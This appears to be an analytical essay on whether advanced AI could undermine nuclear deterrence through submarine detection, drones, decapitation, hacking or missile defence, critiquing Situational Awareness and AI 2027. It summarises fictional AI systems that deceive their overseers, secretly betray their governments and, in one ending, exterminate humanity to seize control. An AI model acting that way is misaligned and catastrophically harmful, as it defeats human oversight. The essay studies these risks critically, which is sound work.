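In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans impede its expansion too much. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

The sailors are the only sign in the plot that an AI's machines can reach submarines. The narrator doesn't say whether these submarines carry missiles, or whether the drones found them underwater or waited for them to surface. By then the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean, so Consensus-1 is searching from factories already at sea. Most importantly, it is apparently in no hurry, unlike an attacker who has to reach every submarine before any can fire.

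Nobody retaliates in the scenario because almost none of the conditions for deterrence hold in 2030. Deterrence needs a leader who recognizes an attack, knows who is responsible and can get an order to a crew, and it needs an attacker who would lose something it values. By then, Consensus-1 has captured the governments and media of both countries, and most people think the problem of controlling AI has been solved. The infection is silent, so nothing appears on radar, and only hours remain once people start dying. Even a submarine commander who worked out what had happened would need to choose a target, and an AI whose factories cover much of the planet could probably survive losing several of them.

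Nuclear weapons do not prevent the takeover in this ending because the people who might have used them trust the attacker and then die. Of Lalwani's three methods, this most closely resembles disabling nuclear command and control, but Consensus-1 and its predecessors gain access to both governments by giving good advice for more than two years. One country could do this to another only if the victim agreed to be governed by the attacker's AI. The takeover therefore depicts an AI killing the populations of two nuclear powers and is not a forecast that America could disarm China.

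AI 2027 also never says what happened to the humans' nuclear advantage. In December 2027, nuclear weapons are one reason for Agent-5 to be careful, but by late 2029 "everyone knows" that the AIs could completely overpower humanity. By then there are far more robots and the AI has a much larger role in the military, and either could explain the change. In a box placed at October 2027, the authors write that they are now guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose specific events anyway because they would have learned less from an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win.

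### War and nuclear threats in the slowdown ending

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* covers war between the United States and China in more detail. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the decision to reassess Agent-4, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. The US government has merged American AI companies' computing power, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that America will soon build an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. It has already been preparing to invade Taiwan.

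A footnote to this passage cites a report which, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, argues that the dynamics of mutual assured destruction (MAD) also apply "to some extent" to AGI. The report is probably Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement in which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI has its project sabotaged by rivals before it succeeds. The comparison supports the idea that China might attack American data centres, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could find China's submarines. China's fear is reasonable only if its leaders doubt that nuclear weapons would protect everything they care about, including their influence abroad.

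Diplomats discuss options including a pause, a joint research project and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither government trusts the other enough, so they do nothing.

In February 2028 the President asks for advice from Safer-3, the system OpenBrain built to replace Agent-4. Safer-3 describes three strategies. America could do nothing and let China overtake it, could make a deal, or could race hard until it has enough of an advantage to "crush them militarily" or destroy China from within "without firing a shot". But Safer-3 warns that China might see this coming and go to war first, and that the war could become nuclear. China is already making vague threats to that effect.

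This is the most explicit passage about nuclear war in either ending. Safer-3 is more believable than Agent-5 because researchers have studied it and found good, though not conclusive, reasons to trust it. But like Aschenbrenner's argument, its advice doesn't explain how America would crush a country that can retaliate with nuclear missiles. Safer-3 says only that the advantage would come "eventually", and at this point the two sides are close. American AI makes research 200 times faster than humans could alone, and Chinese AI makes it 150 times faster. Safer-3 assumes that China's nuclear forces will work until America gains the advantage.

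The President assumes the same and chooses to race. Nobody has told him that America could stop the missiles, but he thinks China may not fight, and that if it does, the two countries can probably reach a deal before the war becomes nuclear.

When researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for a "mirror life" organism, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things and would probably destroy the biosphere. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In both endings, the deadliest weapon an AI devises is biological.

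Only one passage about Russia might concern nuclear weapons. In it, Russia resents being far behind in AI and hints at "strategic countermeasures". This could be a nuclear threat, since governments often use "strategic" for long-range nuclear forces, but the narrator does not explain the phrase or return to it.

Over the following months, factories in both countries build drones and missiles "of many shapes and sizes". AI 2027 does not say whether any of the missiles carry nuclear warheads. In July 2028 DeepCent-2, which is misaligned in this ending too, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4, the American system by then, accepts and tells the White House. The two systems write a decoy treaty for the public, under which both countries will replace their chips and AIs with jointly designed ones. Once most of the chips are new, a country that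 wanted to attack would first have to win "a tough civil war" against its own machines. By August, war has been averted for now.

In AI 2027, China's government falls around 2030. Large pro-democracy protests break out, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. The AIs on both sides had planned this for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and most of the world ends up under a federal government that America clearly controls.

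Here America gets roughly what Aschenbrenner says superintelligence could give it, without disabling any Chinese missiles. The mechanism is easier to believe than a disarming strike in one respect, because nuclear weapons have never protected a government from its own citizens or officials. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of warheads in its arsenal. But the mechanism depends on China having built an AI that would betray it, and on China's leaders having trusted that AI with their security. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to Beijing, the President would have been left with the strategy he chose in February and its risk of nuclear war.

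## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker who wants to disarm a rival has to find its weapons first, unless the rival's own AI betrays it, as China's does in AI 2027. Situational Awareness covers this search in one sentence, where Aschenbrenner writes that better sensor networks and analysis could "locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines" and adds in brackets that the same goes for mobile missile launchers. He doesn't name a sensor or physical signal, or say how much of the ocean the network would cover or how many submarines it would find.

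The claim covers only "current" submarines, so a quieter successor might still avoid detection. A navy can also make its current submarines harder to find by changing their patrols or surrounding them with decoys, and an attacker would need to find them despite these measures.

The sentence also combines data analysis and new sensors, which a superintelligence would supply at very different speeds. It could improve the analysis of existing data from inside a data centre, but somebody has to build a sensor network and put it in the sea or in orbit, and rivals would probably notice. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other countries might not notice a leap in how well the United States processes data it already collects, whereas an ocean full of new sensors would give them a reason to respond and time to do it. The claim is therefore most alarming if analysing existing data could be enough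 to find the weapons.

AI 2027 doesn't specify what signal its undersea drones would use to detect a submarine, and it gives no method specifically for finding mobile missiles.

### From a signal to a strike

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker needs six things:

1. **Signal.** The weapon gives off or reflects something that a sensor can pick up.
2. **Coverage.** A sensor is close enough to pick it up.
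3. **Reporting.** The data reach someone who can use them while they are still fresh.
4. **Identification.** The attacker can tell the weapon from a whale, a lorry or a decoy.
5. **Tracking.** The attacker keeps contact as the weapon moves.
6. **Arrival.** Something that can destroy the weapon gets there before it escapes or fires.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe much the same sequence for hunting submarines and note that it can take hours or even days. They wrote about the technology of 2019 and soon after, so better engineering might overcome some of the obstacles they list. The list still helps separate the problems an AI could solve by thinking from those that would require it to get something built.

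### Submarines at sea

A submarine makes faint noise, its steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and it may leave a slight wake on the surface that radar satellites could see. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might detect a submarine by combining these signals with intercepted messages and reports from spies, even if each clue is too weak to mean anything by itself.

Better analysis could help here, though perhaps not much. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines. He found that only one would improve detection: using AI to process passive sonar (microphones that listen without sending out sound). He considers the gains evolutionary and thinks a threat to ballistic-missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez could judge only the algorithms in unclassified research,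 and a navy may have better ones, but any algorithm can only work with what a sensor has recorded.

The number of sensors an attacker needs depends heavily on how far away each one can detect a submarine. A search area of 20 million square miles, at the low end of Winter-Levy's "tens of millions", is about 52 million square kilometres. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker would need some 660,000 of them. With a range of 50 kilometres, about 6,600 would be enough. The few thousand drones in AI 2027 would each need a range of roughly 75 kilometres. Horowitz and colleagues expect cheap drones to have a short range whatever signal they look for, because they are small and carry little power.

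An attacker could avoid most of this search by waiting outside a rival's ports and following each submarine as it left, which would require far fewer drones. But Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, and Winter-Levy points out that their navies can protect them there with their own underwater sensors. The drones would have to operate for months in the waters where the defender was most likely to find and destroy them.

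Reporting also depends mainly on equipment. Horowitz and colleagues write that underwater messages travel only short distances and carry little data, so a drone needs a relay on the surface or in the air to reach a distant commander. The defender can jam the relay. Better analysis would help, because a drone that could interpret its own recordings would only have to send a position instead of hours of sound. It would still need a working link at the right moment.

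Identification is the task that suits AI best, because it means recognizing a pattern among many similar ones. But the defender can make it harder, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through a powerful underwater loudspeaker. The better the recordings, the more time the attacker would waste on false contacts. Lalwani cited Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who has argued that AI could also improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance.

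The main difficulty in tracking submarines with underwater drones is energy. Most drones run on batteries or fuel cells and have to return to base, so the attacker needs replacements that can take over without losing the submarine. Some gliders draw power from temperature differences in the water and can stay out far longer, but they are too slow to keep up with a submarine. AI might help engineers design better batteries, but the attacker would still have to install them in thousands of drones.

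The last step is easiest if the drone that finds the submarine also carries a weapon. Otherwise a ship or aircraft has to cross the open ocean while the submarine's crew tries to break contact. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that armed drones remove most of that delay, but the attacker still has to coordinate the drones over unreliable links.

A navy would have to complete every step for every submarine in the fleet, probably at nearly the same moment. Even if each of the six steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed against one submarine about 74 percent of the time and against every submarine in a fleet of five about 21 percent of the time. In practice the steps would not be independent, because one excellent sensor might improve several of them at once, or one good decoy might fool the attacker everywhere.

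### The case for transparent oceans

Analysts who expect new technology to expose submarines speak of "transparent oceans". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed recent case for this and supplies much of what Aschenbrenner left out. Pimpale proposes two kinds of satellite. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, day or night and in any weather. Lidar satellites, which measure depth with pulses of light, could find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which covers their normal operating depths. Both would give only temporary positions, so underwater drones would then track the submarines.

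The two kinds of satellite cover some of each other's weaknesses, but not all. The radar depends on a wake, which Pimpale says is visible only in certain conditions, and the lidar needs clear skies. A submarine that moved slowly under cloud, or stayed deeper than 200 metres, might avoid both. It would also have to avoid the drones. Pimpale thinks AI research would make those much better at operating on their own, which would solve the problem of controlling them but still leave the problem of powering them.

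Pimpale argues that hunting submarines on this scale has been too expensive, not physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by automating most of the engineering. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, and he thinks AI could automate most of both. But even if AI eliminated both expenses, production would still account for the remaining 31 to 51 percent, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a component such as a satellite's star tracker pays for design and testing, but he has not shown that they would be large enough.

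Sanchez disagrees with Pimpale about whether money is the problem. Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (SSBN is the US Navy's designation for a ballistic-missile submarine) concludes that space-based sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. It also finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they don't address the limits that searchers face today. For instance, a microphone that is twice as sensitive also picks up twice as much of the ocean's background noise.

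Aschenbrenner could reply that "the foreseeable future" assumes research at human speed, whereas he forecasts a century of research in a few years. That reply is fair for satellites and lidar, which would need a large technical advance. It is weaker where more sensitive instruments would not help, because the attacker would need a new kind of signal and neither Aschenbrenner nor AI 2027 suggests one. Winter-Levy allows that AI might invent something nobody can now anticipate. Governments have good reason to watch for that, but if "could locate" rests on this possibility, it means little more than that nobody has proved it impossible.

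People who have worked on nuclear and defence policy in government take the possibility seriously. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the White House's senior director for arms control, and Chris McGuire, formerly a State Department expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, discuss future AI capabilities that could make the oceans transparent, and what this would mean for nuclear submarines. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the sceptical 2019 study who later worked at the Pentagon, says in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AGI might improve ocean sensing in ways that help counter submarines. He lists this among several possible breakthroughs and says it is hard to know in advance which will come when. Their interest makes the subject worth studying, but it isn't evidence that the signal needed to find submarines exists.

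In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that the Chinese military is already building across the western Pacific to make it harder for American and allied submarines to manoeuvre and hide. The programme shows that a government will pay for large numbers of sensors even without superintelligence. China, rather than the United States, could also be the first to find its rival's submarines, although American submarines can patrol far outside the western Pacific.

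The best evidence that a navy can track a rival's submarines comes from the Cold War. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that by the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet ballistic missile submarines. Winter-Levy thinks the tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike. Both can be right, because tracking almost all the submarines may still leave one untracked, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

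China today is in a somewhat similar position to the Soviet Union. It has few submarines on patrol, and they would have to pass through gaps in the island chain off its coast to get within missile range of the whole United States. An attacker might need to find only one or two. If Aschenbrenner's claim about submarines ever comes true, it will probably come true for China before Russia or the United States. But Horowitz and colleagues note that China's land-based missiles can already reach the targets that its submarines would have to leave home waters to hit. To disarm China, an attacker would therefore have to find the missile trucks as well as the submarines.

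### Missiles on the road

Finding mobile missiles is very different from finding submarines, although Situational Awareness links the two with the word "similarly". A missile truck drives on land, where radar and cameras work, so an attacker does not need to discover a new signal. Analysis can also help much more than it can for submarines. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepts and other data than its analysts can read. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an attacker has plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognize them. Information about their weight and speed is also public.

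Road-mobile missiles produce signals that satellites can detect and report quickly by radio. Better analysis could do much of the identification and greatly narrow the search area, but frequent coverage still requires satellites or aircraft. Pimpale proposes using the same radar satellites to find missile trucks as to find submarines. For trucks, his proposal avoids the hardest question, which is whether the target leaves a visible trace. Radar also works at night and through cloud, both of which used to help conceal the trucks.

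Tracking and arrival are the harder links. According to Winter-Levy, the usual plan for such an attack is to find a launcher's approximate position and bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. That area grows with the square of the distance the launcher's truck could have driven since it was last sighted. Suppose a truck can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead disables any truck within 5 kilometres. The table shows roughly how many warheads the attacker would need for each launcher if the blasts did not overlap.

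| Age of last sighting | Flight time of the attacking missile | How far the truck could get | Area to bombard | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 36 km | about 4,070 sq km | 52 |
| None, the attacker is watching at launch | 30 minutes | 20 km | about 1,260 sq km | 16 |
| None, the attacker is watching at launch | 10 minutes | 7 km | about 140 sq km | 2 |

The figures are rough, and the real areas would be smaller because roads limit which way trucks can go. The 24-minute gap comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who have argued that technology is making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. According to Horowitz and colleagues, they assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft watch from longer range in between. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United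 States and China or Russia. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path takes 10 minutes to reach a target up to 2,000 kilometres away.

Against China's 28 or so DF-41 launchers, an attacker in the first row would need about 1,460 warheads, more than four-fifths of the number the United States has deployed. In the second row it would need about 450, and in the third fewer than 60. China has other mobile missiles, so the full totals would be higher. Even so, the attack goes from nearly impossible to feasible as the sightings become more recent and the missiles faster. Better analysis alone can't bring about either improvement, because continuous surveillance requires more satellites or aircraft, and a ten-minute strike requires submarines waiting near the enemy's coast. AI could make the surveillance more useful by recognizing each launcher as soon as it appeared.

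Winter-Levy notes that a defender could simply make its launchers drive faster. By the same arithmetic, doubling their speed quadruples the area that the attacker has to bombard, but it also raises the risk of accidents with nuclear missiles. Lalwani lists other simple measures, which she credits to a study by Thomas MacDonald. A country can hang netting over its roads and send out decoy trucks that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, opening gaps in coverage through which real launchers could move. She thinks attacking them would be too provocative in peacetime but plausible during a conflict.

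None of this helps much if the launchers are in their garages. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at base in peacetime, so an attacker who strikes without warning already knows where they are. Most submarines are in port as well. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the defender could fire. This makes a surprise attack the most promising kind of disarming strike, and the kind that depends least on better detection on land. A country that distrusted its rival's AI could keep more launchers on the move in peacetime, as it already can in a crisis.

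Pimpale expects satellites and AI to find most mobile launchers after they have dispersed, but he concedes that the defender can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI would improve the search enough to change a government's decision about using nuclear weapons. As with submarines, the attacker has to track the whole force, not just one truck. Horowitz and colleagues also object that Lieber and Press assume all the attacker's sensors work and the enemy doesn't interfere with them, which fits a surprise attack better than a war that has already begun.

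The defender's cheap measures also leave the attacker unsure whether it has succeeded. If an AI reports that it has found 28 launchers, some of them may be decoys, and other launchers may be in tunnels it has never seen. The attacker can't know that the list is complete without knowing that it has seen through every trick. Lalwani asked the listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine someone telling the president that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have no way to test that claim before ordering the attack.

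## Sabotage by small drones and attacks on command

An attacker that can't find every weapon from a distance could still send small drones to find and break them up close, or stop launch orders from reaching the crews. Aschenbrenner raises both possibilities in Situational Awareness, but he gives the drones one sentence and hacking a few phrases. He adds in parentheses that new science might switch the weapons off from afar. He never describes who can order a launch or how the order reaches a submarine. He refers to nuclear command only with the word "decapitate" and in general claims about hacking militaries.

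### Mouse-sized drones

Aschenbrenner describes "millions or billions" of mouse-sized drones that would slip behind enemy lines, secretly locate the nuclear forces, and disable them. The only improvement he mentions is better stealth.

Large numbers could make up for poor sensors, because a drone a few metres from a missile truck hardly needs to search for it. A billion drones spread evenly over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would come to about 100 per square kilometre, but with only a million, each would have to search about ten square kilometres. The phrase "millions or billions" therefore covers two quite different weapons, and a swarm of billions would need robot factories that don't exist yet.

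Situational Awareness gives no range or power source for the drones. China's new silo fields are far inland, and a machine the size of a mouse can't carry much energy. It would need enough energy to travel, search and stay ready for an attack that might begin weeks later.

Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the drones would communicate either. They would have to act at nearly the same time, since the first broken missile would alert the defender. Radio signals could coordinate them but might also reveal them. If the drones sent no signals, a president would have to order the attack without knowing how many had reached their targets.

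A larger number of drones is also harder to keep secret. Suppose each drone had a one-in-a-million chance of being found before the attack. With a million drones, the chance that somebody would find at least one is about 63 percent. With a billion, people would find about a thousand. Finding a single drone in a missile garage could lead a country to put its nuclear forces on alert, and its engineers would then know what to look for. They might build machines to hunt the rest, as both countries do in 2029 in *AI 2027*.

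It is also unclear what such a small machine could do to a missile. The most specific suggestion comes from a critic, Oscar Delaney of IAPS, who imagines miniature drones setting off small explosions that temporarily block the launch mechanisms. He estimates that dozens of warheads might survive even a fairly successful attack. Two dozen warheads are about 4 percent of China's stockpile of 620, so his objection would hold even if the drones disabled 96 percent of it. If the drones only blocked the missiles temporarily, the attacker would also have to destroy the missiles before crews could clear the damage.

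Delaney lists counterpoints to many of the arguments he collects but none to this one, though he says he doesn't endorse every argument on his list. He still sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think the difficulty of disarming China would reassure its leaders. Pimpale comes closest to replying to the objection, agreeing that even a well-executed attack would probably miss some weapons, but thinks missile defences could stop those. The drones couldn't reach submarines on patrol in any case.

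### Killing the leaders

To "decapitate" an enemy usually means to kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Aschenbrenner applies the word to nuclear forces without defining it. Shortly afterwards, he suggests that a country only months ahead might use smaller drone swarms to "threaten instant death for every opposing leader", along with officials and their families.

Threatened leaders could order a launch instead of giving in. Killing them prevents this only if nobody else can give the order, and it might leave nobody with the authority to surrender or to accept the deal that Aschenbrenner wants America to offer.

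A government can protect itself by delegating launch authority in advance, though Goldstein and Salib warn that this makes a rogue launch more likely. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) describes the "always/never rule" behind the American command system, which requires that the weapons always work exactly as ordered and that nobody ever use them without the president's explicit authorization. Delegation helps meet the first requirement but weakens the safeguard against unauthorized use.

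Britain accepts some of that risk. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear strike has destroyed their country. If they conclude that it has, they open a "letter of last resort," in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate. Killing the prime minister wouldn't change the letter, and an attacker wouldn't know what was in it.

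Russia's arrangement is less clear. Winter-Levy described the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, as designed to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. Pimpale writes that it only passed launch authority to people in a bunker, who could then decide whether to launch. He cites an interview in which Colonel Danilevich, a retired Soviet officer, said the Soviets briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of an accidental war too great. On either account, an attack on the Kremlin alone would not rule out retaliation. If Pimpale is right, though, the attacker might still prevent retaliation by cutting off the bunker.

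China may be more vulnerable to decapitation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to delegate important decisions, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as a command structure that makes this a rule. If nobody in China could order a launch after its leader's death, decapitation would be most promising against the country Aschenbrenner most wants to beat. The British letter, the clearest safeguard against decapitation, protects a country that neither *AI 2027* nor *Situational Awareness* treats as a rival. But governments have good reason to keep their emergency arrangements secret, and an attacker would risk its own cities by assuming that China had none.

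Pimpale estimates that even with a working backup, transferring authority after the leaders' deaths would probably take longer than 30 minutes, about the flight time of a land-based missile between America and China. China could lose its silos in that time, but a submarine at sea could wait much longer for an order.

### Disrupting a military and stopping a launch

Aschenbrenner writes that superhuman hacking could "cripple much of an adversary's military force" and later that it could "shut down pre-superintelligence militaries". Either might decide a conventional war, because an army constantly needs working radios, radars and fuel deliveries. Nuclear retaliation needs only one crew with working missiles to receive one valid order. An attacker who blocked nine out of ten communication channels would probably cripple an army, but the launch order could still arrive through the tenth.

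Retaliation also does not depend on every function of nuclear command. Hays lists five functions for the American system, including detecting attacks, planning, and letting the president confer with advisers. A hacker who disabled those three would do great damage, but the president could still send an order as long as the channels for transmitting it worked.

Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American command network, including infrared satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. She says some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or target warning satellites, but doesn't think it would make the bunkers easier to destroy. He considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to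 assess.

The isolation that IAPS relies on, known as an "air gap", stops an attacker from breaking in over the internet, so the attacker has to get malicious code inside through a person, a device or a supplier. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got in this way and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But Iran went on enriching uranium, whereas an attack on nuclear command would have to work almost completely, at a time the attacker chose. A command system also can't be fully sealed off, because warnings have to come in and orders have to go out, often by radio. An attacker can try to jam those signals without hacking anything.

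IAPS's objection concerns what a country could do, but countries may not do it well. Hays reports that America is replacing analogue parts of its command system with digital ones, which brings vulnerabilities the old ones lacked. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, also plans to use AI to speed up human decisions, though its commander, General Anthony Cotton, promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop". More software gives hackers more to attack, so Aschenbrenner could fairly argue that governments are making the problem easier for a superintelligence.

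Backup channels are the stronger defence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear powers use systems that run on different frequencies and different software, and that some may not be digital. A flaw in one program won't necessarily exist in another, so an attacker would need a way into each system and would probably have to keep that access undetected until the day of the attack. It also couldn't test its malware on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It could test on a copy, but the copy would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. A superintelligence would presumably find more flaws and build better copies, but it couldn't copy a backup channel it hadn't discovered.

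Hacking would be more useful to an attacker who only needed to cause a delay. For a country to launch its missiles on warning, Pimpale explains, six things must happen in order:

1. Sensors detect a large attack.
2. The data reach the country's leaders.
3. The leaders work out who is attacking and how.
4. The launch orders and codes reach the crews.
5. The crews carry out the launch.
6. The missiles get far enough away to be safe from the incoming warheads.

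If hackers delayed any of these for long enough, the attacker could destroy many missiles in their silos. Pimpale thinks AI would help most directly here, because hacking depends mostly on software and intelligence. He also considers hacking the hardest method to guarantee, since a defender who discovered the hackers might raise its alert level. In his view, a disarming strike requires disrupting launch on warning, but the attacker would still have to deal with the weapons that survive the first attack. Winter-Levy similarly thinks hacking might give the attacker time to hunt submarines and mobile launchers.

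Interfering with warning systems could also cause the launch that the attacker wants to prevent. In 1980, as Pimpale recounts, the American national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski received a call in the middle of the night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when a second call told him it was a false alarm. The cause was either a training tape or a faulty computer chip. An attacker who confused such a system couldn't be sure that the people relying on it would wait.

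AI systems are already capable hackers in 2026. Pimpale writes in AI Frontiers that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks attackers could use this ability to confuse or delay launch-on-warning systems, but he considers it unlikely that anyone could hack those systems outright. Public tests are a good reason to check nuclear command systems carefully, but they don't show how many of those systems an attacker could reach, because testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can only use targets they are allowed to attack. Finding a flaw in software that the tester can examine is also easier than reaching an isolated military network and disabling it at the right moment. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

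### The failed cyberattack in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes one set of cyberattacks on an isolated target, and they mostly fail. In the scenario's February 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work in parallel. After China steals the model, the American president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese AI project DeepCent. But China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It has closed the site's external connections and kept groups inside the project separate. The attacks fail to do "serious, immediate damage", and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

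AI 2027 imagines this event, so it isn't evidence about real networks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues apparently expected isolation to hold against large numbers of hackers nearly as good as the best humans, though their wording leaves room for minor or delayed damage. The target was also a data centre, which can keep working without outside connections. Nuclear command is harder to isolate because it has to link sensors, leaders and crews, often across thousands of kilometres, but the nuclear powers have had decades to prepare it to withstand attack.

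China's theft of Agent-2 earlier that month succeeds because an insider helps. In a box beside the story, AI 2027 presents a scenario in which an employee's credentials give China access to about 25 servers. Each leaks about 4 percent of the model, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. An insider could also help an attacker get into nuclear command. But to prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to block every route by which an order could travel, whereas a thief only has to get one complete copy out.

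In August, American officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The failed attack doesn't settle this, because OpenBrain's systems have improved greatly by then and AI 2027 never describes an attempt to use them against nuclear command. A country that had lost its radars and satellites would be blind, but it would not be defenseless if its submarines could still fire. In November of the race ending, Agent-5 uses prototypes and presentations to persuade OpenBrain's overseers that it could carry out "untraceable cyberattacks on China". AI 2027 doesn't show any of these attacks or specify their targets.

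### Switching the weapons off

Aschenbrenner gives "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as an example of what "completely new scientific and technological paradigms" might allow. He doesn't say what physical mechanism would do this, which part of a weapon it would disable or how far away it would work, so physicists have no mechanism to examine. Nor can a test disprove the suggestion, as it could a claim that a sensor can detect a submarine 50 kilometres away, because no test could show that future science will never find a way to deactivate a warhead.

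Aschenbrenner could point out that people have correctly predicted unknown weapons before. He opens the chapter with a passage from Winston Churchill's 1924 essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?*, which asks whether someone might find a bomb "no bigger than an orange" with the force of a thousand tons of cordite, an explosive. The first atomic bombs, built two decades later, were far more powerful than that, though each weighed more than four tons. But other writers of the period expected death rays, which never arrived, and nobody in 1924 could have known which prediction to believe.

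If someone did propose a mechanism, critics could check it. It would have to reach warheads inside submarines and deep storage sites, and work on designs the attacker had never seen. The attacker could test it only on its own warheads, so it still couldn't be sure that "all" of its rival's warheads had stopped working.

Aschenbrenner's case doesn't rest on remote deactivation, since he writes that his other methods come "without even considering" new paradigms. But the possibility of new paradigms doesn't defend those methods. If critics show that drones would miss too many warheads, replying that a superintelligence might discover something else concedes the point. Pimpale avoids this problem by relying on known technologies, so critics can dispute his estimates of cost and detection range.

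## Missile defence and the warheads that survive

Missile defence is also a known technology, and Situational Awareness claims that better sensors and targeting could improve it dramatically. It adds that if there is an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots, those factories "could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". Earlier in the chapter, Aschenbrenner tells readers to think of "millions of missile interceptors". The two figures are consistent, since 2,000 interceptors for each missile of a rival with 500 long-range missiles would make a million.

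Missile defence would also make up for failures in the other methods, and Pimpale thinks a disarming strike is viable only with it.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which he says Iran launched 300 missiles and Israeli, American and allied defences intercepted "99%" of them. The total is about right, but more than half of the weapons were drones. The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles fly like small aircraft, while ballistic missiles are carried above the atmosphere by rockets and fall on their targets at high speed. The drones took hours to arrive, and fighter jets shot many of them down on the way.

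Only the ballistic missiles resemble the weapons that Russia or China would fire at the United States, and a larger share of them got through than the overall figure suggests. American officials told reporters that at least nine ballistic missiles hit Israeli air bases, and that about half of those launched failed at launch or crashed before reaching Israel. If both counts are right, about 60 reached the defences and nine got through, so the defences stopped about 85 percent.

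Later attacks support the same conclusion. In October 2024 Iran fired almost 200 ballistic missiles with less warning, and satellite photographs showed more than 30 impacts at a single air base. Israel may have chosen to let some land, since it saves interceptors by ignoring missiles that will do little harm. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles over twelve days, and Israeli officials put the success rate of their defences at 86 percent. That is impressive against conventional explosives, but at the same rate about one in seven nuclear warheads would reach its target.

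The attacks do support Aschenbrenner on one point, that defenders run short of interceptors. According to press reports, American forces fired more than 100 of their high-altitude THAAD interceptors during the twelve days in June, out of a stock of several hundred. Factories that could replace them in a week would have greatly eased the shortage.

### Intercontinental missiles and decoys

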